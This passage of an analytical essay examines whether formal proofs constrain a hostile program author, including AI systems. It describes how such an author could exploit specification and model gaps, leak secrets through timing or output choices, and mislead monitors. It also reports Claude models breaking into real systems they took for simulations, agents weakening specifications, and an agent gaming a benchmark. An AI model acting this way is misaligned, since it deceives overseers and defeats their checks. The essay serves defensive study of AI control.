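Gaps that do no harm in existing software may therefore still be useful to a hostile author. The registers missing from CompCert's model did no harm, and the seL4 cache fault threatened only systems that gave programs certain capabilities. An attacker can use such a gap only if existing software happens to expose it, but an author can write software that exposes it.

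Vanegue argues that if designers know in advance which invariants they need to check, they can include the relevant details in the model, but if an attacker can add code, the attacker can use any detail the designers left out.

Linux has faced such authors for years. Its *eBPF verifier* analyzes the small programs that users load into the kernel, including programs written to evade its checks. It isn't a proof checker in the strict sense, but it too relies on a simplified model of what a program does.

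Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, describes a fault in the verifier's 2016 version. Processors can read the same 64 bits as a signed or an unsigned number, and $-8$ read as unsigned is 18,446,744,073,709,551,608. The verifier stored the smallest and largest values each number in a program could have, but it could take the smallest from an unsigned comparison and the largest from a signed one. The number $-8$ passes both an unsigned check that it is at least 0 and a signed check that it is at most 1. The verifier would conclude that the number was 0 or 1, and would allow the program to write 8 bytes before the start of its memory.

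Since 2017 the verifier has kept separate signed and unsigned ranges, which exposes the problem. Honest programmers have little reason to mix signed and unsigned comparisons in this way, so many honest programs could have passed the old verifier without revealing the fault.

A timing channel can also leak more when the sender is designed to exploit it. On one chip running seL4, a purpose-built sender leaked 7 bits per observation. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in 37 observations, or about a ninth of a second.

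### What AI systems have found outside the models

The argument also requires the author to know the unmodelled layers better than the specification's writers do. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some were in projects that people had fuzzed for years, and some had gone unnoticed for decades.

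One of these bugs came from an unstated assumption in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF's compression method builds a table of repeated patterns and replaces each pattern with a short code. When the table is full, the compressor inserts an extra code to clear it. Claude found that these extra codes could make the output longer than the input and overflow the memory set aside for it. Tests that covered every line and branch could still have missed the bug, because triggering it requires a particular sequence of operations.

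Later models have found flaws in more heavily defended software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model found, including ones on Chrome and Safari and one that runs an attacker's code on a Linux machine without any action by the user. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft was struggling to fix flaws in its software quickly enough.

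The most relevant bugs here are *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks an implicit rule without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding them with a language model. Pogorelec describes the set-up in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old source code containing 21 known bugs from four libraries. In some trials they also told it which rule the code broke. A bug counted as found if Claude supplied an input on which the old and repaired versions gave different results.

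| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

(*Symbolic execution* analyses a program with unknowns in place of particular inputs. Claude found those 13 bugs by reading the code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them.)

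A hostile author knows which rule their program breaks, but a reviewer may not have thought of the rule. The difference between 11 and 20 suggests that this advantage matters a lot, even when both use the same model. The evidence is limited because the benchmark is small and its bugs were accidents that nobody was trying to hide. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, adds that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs.

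Models are also improving quickly at reviewing code without being told the rule. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The researchers then found new bugs in programs that check other people's code. According to Antipov, the informal-proof method exposed more than a hundred soundness violations in the eBPF verifier. One, present since 2020, let a local user gain extra privileges. The verifier had applied a pointer rule to a comparison of only 32 bits, so it accepted a dangerous memory read. The researchers also found several dozen type-safety violations in the Rust compiler. In one, the compiler accepted a program that used stack memory after its release, an error that the language guarantees will not occur.

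Another flaw, in the open hardware module Caliptra, let an attacker replace the firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before it was loaded. Even a perfect check would not have prevented this, because the replacement firmware was never checked.

Claude has also made progress in attacking cryptographic algorithms, which proofs about code usually assume are secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use.

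Most of these reports come from Anthropic, which sells the models, but the bugs are real enough that Apple and the Linux developers have been fixing them. Together, the reports support the premise well for ordinary software outside the verification boundary. They support it less well for hardware, because none of the findings is a new physical effect like those behind Spectre and RowHammer.

The reviewers have to think of every gap that matters, since the author can use any one they miss. The author therefore doesn't have to know more than the reviewers about everything.

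### Proving the harmful program correct

A hostile author has to find a program in $D$ and also prove that it meets the specification. Until recently, the proof would have stopped almost anyone. It is a much smaller obstacle now that AI agents can write proofs for a whole kernel or, as Anthropic showed, for the compiled code of 123 libraries.

A hostile author may have to prove little extra to include harmful behaviour. If the model has no clock, two versions of a function that differ only in their delays behave identically in it. The author still has to prove that any added code terminates and leaves the right values in memory, but doesn't have to explain what the delays are for. The author also doesn't have to justify harmful behaviour that the model can represent if the specification allows it.

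Unless there is a soundness bug or a false axiom, a hostile author can't prove the theorem for a program that violates the specification in the model. For example, if the specification requires memory safety, the proof will fail for a program that writes outside its memory in the model.

### Has a model done this?

None of the studies of AI-written proofs described so far reports a model knowingly exploiting a gap in a formal specification to do something its users didn't want. But none of them looked for this, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

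The security incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026 show a different kind of harmful behaviour. In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that they had been told were simulations. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept to the exercises they had been given and didn't try to hide what they had done. The incidents didn't involve a formal specification.

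During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later tested an automated monitor on the record of that incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An author's explanation of why an odd piece of code is there could mislead a program's reviewer in the same way.

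Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts, but it was looking for internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that chose a harmful program from those a specification allowed. Such a case would be hard to recognise anyway, since the program would have a valid proof and might pass all its tests.

A hostile author could also be a person using an obedient model. The contractors Mark Adams worried about in 2012, for example, could ask a model to look for gaps in the specification instead of soundness bugs.

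## What would limit such an author?

An author who must supply a valid proof can't submit a program that violates the specification in the model. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much this requirement would restrict an AI far more capable than any person. They have mostly argued about AI systems that act in the physical world, but the dispute is about the same two gaps that appear in verified software.

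### Proofs as a limit on any intelligence

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry proofs of safety. They argue that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible", however intelligent it is. Finding a proof may take enormous skill, but checking one is easy, and a checker for the Metamath proof system is only 300 lines of Python. They would therefore let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

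Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

This is right for a machine that the axioms describe completely. But a hostile author exploits cases where the property has a proof and the axioms leave something out. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this problem is unsolved for hardware, and list formal models of devices and of tampering among the challenges for future work. They are less cautious about specifications, and call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Yet a login program that leaks the password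 through its running time could meet that specification, because a thief who learns the password this way logs in with valid credentials.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, makes the guarantee explicitly conditional. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

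To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. In a simple example, the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A policy that is safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, this is only about 0.37. An $\epsilon$ measured during ordinary operation also no longer applies when the author is hostile. If the model is ordinarily wrong in one situation out of a thousand, a program that deliberately steers into that situation will meet it far more often.

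Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that adequate models of the physical world are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Fetzer made the general point about proofs and machines in 1988, and Dickson adds evidence about how far off the models are. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

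Dickson also cites the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson also asks how a buyer with a valid proof about a physical machine would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.

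### What each side has said since

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees may be correct even though it can't predict the temperature. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*: it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. In the notation used earlier, it makes $\mathrm{Beh}_{\mathrm{real}}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}_M(P)$ true by enlarging the right-hand side.

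For viruses, Ammann suggests rejecting a sequence unless a check shows that none of the viral proteins could help the virus enter a human cell. This check doesn't require simulating a whole body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is too hard at present. It also doesn't cover the other danger that Dickson mentions, which is DNA that someone inserts directly into a cell.

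Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, gives a simpler answer. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that a DNA synthesizer makes nothing else. That specification is much easier to write, but its value depends on the board's list.

Ammann also claims less than Tegmark and Omohundro did. The proposal is for AI systems that cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. It is unclear how this limit applies to an effect like RowHammer, which needed no new physics but still surprised people who relied on ordinary models of memory. Ammann also excludes chatbots and tasks that depend heavily on what particular people do.

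Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, replied under the same post that the plans were "vaporware". He doubted that anyone could make an overapproximation that was both sound and tight enough to be useful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. The proofs about xv6 and the open-source libraries have since shown that the software part of the programme works, but there is no comparable demonstration for advanced AI systems that control physical equipment.

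In late 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed the direction of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. This only weakly supports Dickson, because ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to AI progressing faster than expected, not to a failure to model physical systems.

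In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann still aims to reach energy and transport later, and acknowledges that as proofs grow, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The two sides now agree on more than they did in 2024, since Dickson also thinks it is worth verifying the code of AI systems that may run power plants and water treatment.

### Leaving the author fewer choices

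Some practical measures limit a hostile author without anyone having to predict what the author will try.

Somebody other than the author should write the specification and finish it before the author starts, so that the author can't weaken it, as agents did in the xv6 project. Any gaps in the specification will remain, though, and the author can study the finished text for weaknesses. If a copy of the author helped write the specification, it may have left out a clause that the author didn't want.

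One drawback of fixing the specification early is that people often find out what they want only by using a program, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues. For example, someone may not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has processed the first four-figure one. One compromise is to let people tighten the specification later but not loosen it. The new set of allowed behaviours $S'$ is then a subset of the old set $S$, so any program the old specification excluded stays excluded.

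A complete functional specification narrows the specification gap much more than a list of properties does. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names. The agent made the store six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of saving them, and the result passed every correctness test. Nobody had thought to require the store to save its data. An attempt to prove that every read returns the last value written, for all possible values, would have failed.

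A specification that allows only one output for each input also stops the author from hiding information in the choice of output. Ammann proposes the same restriction for an AI's answers. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, and that choice reveals at most one bit.

A reader commented that the AI could also send information through how long it takes. Requiring a unique answer is also easier than requiring a unique program, because even a complete specification leaves the author free to choose the code, and therefore its running time, memory use and power consumption.

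Fixed-time execution prevents the author from choosing delays. The operating system holds each result until a set time, so the observer learns nothing from when it arrives. The operating system has to do this because the author's program can't be trusted to wait. Fixed-time execution narrows the timing part of the model gap, but other programs on the machine may still learn something from shared caches unless the system also has time protection.

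The set time must also be longer than the longest possible run. If nobody has proved that it is, the program can run late on inputs of its choice. Each run can then reveal one bit by finishing on time or late. The operator can reduce this leak by shutting the system down after the first late result. There are then only $n+1$ possible histories of $n$ runs, so a million runs reveal at most

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}001) \approx 20$$

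bits. Differences in power use remain.

Many leaks are harmless on an isolated machine because nobody is there to receive them. Without a network or other programs, no attacker on the machine can time its caches. A machine with few devices also needs a smaller model, which is easier to test. Omohundro similarly says that proofs about software are enough if attackers can use only the digital channels the designers provided, but that physical attacks require a model of the device.

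Even on an isolated machine, a hostile program could act through its output, which someone will carry to other machines, or through whatever it stores for its next run. To remove that stored data, the operator should restart the machine from a fixed copy each time. The program could still try to corrupt its own machine's memory through RowHammer. Dickson asks which machine the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to answer this, but accepts that people also need to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

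Keeping programs small helps reviewers find specification gaps. seL4 has about 0.6 lines of abstract specification for each line of C, and the xv6 console theorem uses about 0.7 lines of definitions for each line of the kernel. At these ratios, the specification of a 100-line program fits on two pages. Reviewers can also read all the code and question details such as a pointless loop.

Small size used to matter mainly because proofs were expensive. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of the code size. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of $n$ lines would need

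$$20 \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2$$

person-years, or 2,000 for a program of 100,000 lines. For xv6, the formula gives about nine person-years, but with AI agents two researchers finished in 102 days. Reading the specification is now more likely to be the limit than proving it. And a small program can still be harmful, since a delay that occurs on one particular input takes only a few instructions.

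A second implementation from an independent source can expose wrong outputs, including those caused by hardware faults. If the specification allows only one output, any disagreement means that at least one implementation's output is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would then fail together about once in a million.

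The programs must fail independently. If one in ten of those failures has a cause that both programs share, they fail together about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Two copies of the same AI model might even choose the same trigger for a hidden fault without communicating. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that adding more AI agents as reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete specification and model. A second implementation also doesn't protect secrecy, because it is another program that could leak the secret.

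### Sorting a list and managing a power grid

Suppose a hostile author has to write a stable sort, which someone else has already specified so completely that every list has exactly one correct output. The operator runs the program alone on a machine that restarts for every job, compares its output with that of an independent program, and releases the results at a fixed time. The author can't hide information in the order of the records or in the delay. They can make the program use more power or never finish, but extra power use is of little use to them if nobody measures it, and the operator will notice if the program doesn't finish. The main remaining danger is a hardware fault that changes the output, which the comparison is likely to reveal.

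Now suppose the task is to "manage the power grid safely". Part of this is easy to state. Supply has to match demand at every moment, or the grid's frequency drifts from its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe. A specification can require the frequency to stay within set limits.

A highly simplified model shows what a proof of this would establish. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the target after step $t$, and suppose the controller makes

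$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t.$$

To prove that disturbances die out, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. Here $V(x) = x^2$ works whenever $a$ is between $-1$ and 1. If $a = 0.8$, a deviation of 0.5 hertz shrinks to about 0.05 after ten steps. But if the real grid under an unusual load behaves as if $a = 1.05$, the deviation grows to about 0.8 hertz over the same ten steps, even though the proof about the model is still valid. A hostile author who knew which loads have this effect could steer the grid towards them.

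Real grids have far more variables, and the controller may be a neural network. Ammann writes that a direct proof that such a network keeps a grid stable "may not be tractable". The alternative is to train a second network as the Lyapunov function and have a small, trusted program check it. Tegmark and Omohundro would prefer to replace the neural network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case, much easier than a grid controller, in which a tool extracted an addition algorithm from a network and his group proved it correct for all numbers.

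Engineers could also require the proof to hold for every $a$ in a wide range, and watch the grid for signs that it has left that range. In one design that Ammann describes, the AI may control the system only while a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety, so the verifier has to look only about two steps ahead. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to check whether the model still fits, although Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed the guarantee. The larger problem is that a monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, and a hostile author would look for something they don't measure.

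Even perfect control of the frequency leaves the author many choices. Suppose supply falls short and the program has to disconnect 10 of 20 similar districts. It can do this in

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

ways, all of which protect the frequency equally well. The program could always disconnect the district with a particular factory, or use its choice to send 17 bits to an accomplice. Rules about taking turns would prevent some of this. People would then need more rules for hospitals, for crews repairing the lines, and for situations that nobody has met yet.

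Krentsel and colleagues argue that no one can generally certify that a specification gap or a model gap is closed "in an open, changing world". Listing every condition that might matter would require a model that omits nothing relevant. Replacing the list with a formal rule that predicts people's judgments would require something close to a simulation of those people. They don't prove this, but the argument applies much more strongly to a power grid, where equipment, demand and public expectations keep changing, than to the sorting example.

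### Where the guarantee stops being useful

The table places some intermediate tasks between these two.

| Task | Could a specification determine every output? | What the model has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Stable sort on an isolated machine | Yes | The processor and memory |
| Encapsulation in ML-KEM | Yes, if its random numbers count as input | Also timing and anything else an attacker can measure |
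| An operating-system kernel | Largely, in thousands of lines | Also devices, interrupts and other cores |
| Keeping a grid's frequency within limits | No, but the limits are easy to state | Also generators, power lines and demand |
| "Manage the power grid safely" | No | Also weather, markets and people |

A guarantee about a whole program probably stops being useful against a hostile author once the program is about the size of a kernel. The xv6 console theorem covers only a few commands, yet it depends on thousands of lines of definitions. A guarantee about a particular property, such as memory isolation, remains useful for larger programs and rules out many attacks.

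Some evidence suggests that such guarantees hold up in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. But the attackers were trying to break software written by honest people.

A guarantee about the grid's frequency limits is only as reliable as the model of the grid. Self-driving cars are the closest existing comparison. Companies have invested heavily in making them safe, and some use formal verification, yet Dickson notes that none comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. Even Ammann doesn't expect the method to work where safety depends on how individual people behave.

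So the main disagreement is about physical systems that scientists understand well, and neither side has evidence from a hostile author working on such systems. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals included funding for teams to test verified systems by attacking them. A more direct test would have the attackers write the program themselves, to a specification someone else had fixed in advance, and see whether reviewers found what was wrong with it.
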